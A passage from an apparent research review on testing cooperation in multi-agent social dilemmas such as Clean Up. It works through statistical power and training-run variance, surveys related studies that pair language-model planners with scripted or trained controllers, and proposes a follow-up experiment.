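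This calculation assumes one yes-or-no result per episode, such as whether the agent picked "clean" at its first opportunity. An episode contains many choices, but they are correlated because a planner that picks "clean" once tends to pick it again. With *m* choices per episode and a correlation of ρ between them, the total number of choices needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 20 choices per episode and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the researcher needs about 2,580 choices, or 129 episodes. As in OpenSocialJax, players in the same game don't count as separate episodes.

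The direct-action condition needs by far the most language-model calls. In a 1,000-step game with seven players, it makes 7,000 calls per episode, or 2.7 million for 385 episodes. A planner that chooses a subgoal every 20 steps makes 350 calls per episode, or about 135,000 in total.

Running more episodes can't make up for training only one controller, because another training run might have produced a better or worse one. Mao and Perrault's *Clean Up* results show how large this variation can be, though training there changed the planner rather than the controller. One run with Qwen3-4B averaged 93 apples over 20 test games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86 to 101 that covers only the variation between games. Five separate runs with another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, averaged 106 apples with a standard deviation of 51, which gives an interval of roughly 43 to 169.

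If the cooperation rate varied between separately trained controllers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between scripted and trained controllers would take at least eight training runs, even with unlimited games for each. Comparing two ways of training controllers would take about 16 runs of each. Comparing planners takes fewer runs because every planner can use the same controllers, which cancels out much of the variation between controllers. Mao and Perrault started all conditions in their tests from the same maps and random seeds, which helps in the same way.

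As in the King of the Hill study, finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the conditions are equally good. Suppose the smallest drop in cooperation that matters is 10 percentage points. If the cooperation rate is near 50 per cent and training the controller really makes no difference, about 310 independent episodes per condition give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a drop that large.

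### What researchers have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to combine a language-model planner, trained controllers and a game in which each player can gain by defecting. Several come close:

| Study or agent | Planner | Controller | Do the players' interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMA | Language model | Trained | No |
| L2M2 | Language model | Trained | No |
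| Hösch and colleagues | Language model | Trained | Only between teams |
| Hypothetical Minds | Language model | Scripted | Yes, in most of its games |
| Mao and Perrault | Language model, frozen or trained | Scripted | The games are dilemmas, but training used the team's reward |
| Guo and colleagues | Language model | None | Yes |
| Piche and colleagues | Trained language model | None | Yes |
| Gallego | None during play | Program written by a language model | The games are dilemmas, but all players run the same program |
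| OPRE, as tested by Agapiou and colleagues | Trained network | Trained | Yes, in many of its games |
| HA² | Trained network | Trained | No |

Two other systems join language models to trained agents. In *Language-Driven Coordination and Learning in Multi-Agent Simulation Environments* (2025), a central language model reads a summary of the whole game and gives every agent a subgoal. The agents learn from the game's reward and from an extra training signal for following their subgoals. Because one coordinator directs everyone, the setup can't show whether each player would choose to cooperate. *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025) describes trained agents that fight simulated wildfires with occasional advice from a language model. These agents did better than agents that got no advice or got it from fixed rules, but the task isn't a social dilemma.

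The quickest way to fill the gap may be to adapt Mao and Perrault's version of *Clean Up*. It already has a list of subgoals and tests for whether each is complete, and those tests could supply the reward for training a controller. The researcher would have to reward each player only for its own apples and use a stronger planner, since the untrained small model collected no apples even with the list of subgoals. Claude Opus 5.5, which kept cleaning among free-riders in OpenSocialJax, would be a natural candidate for the planner. The same experiment should include *Commons Harvest*, because it is the stricter test of a cooperative prior.
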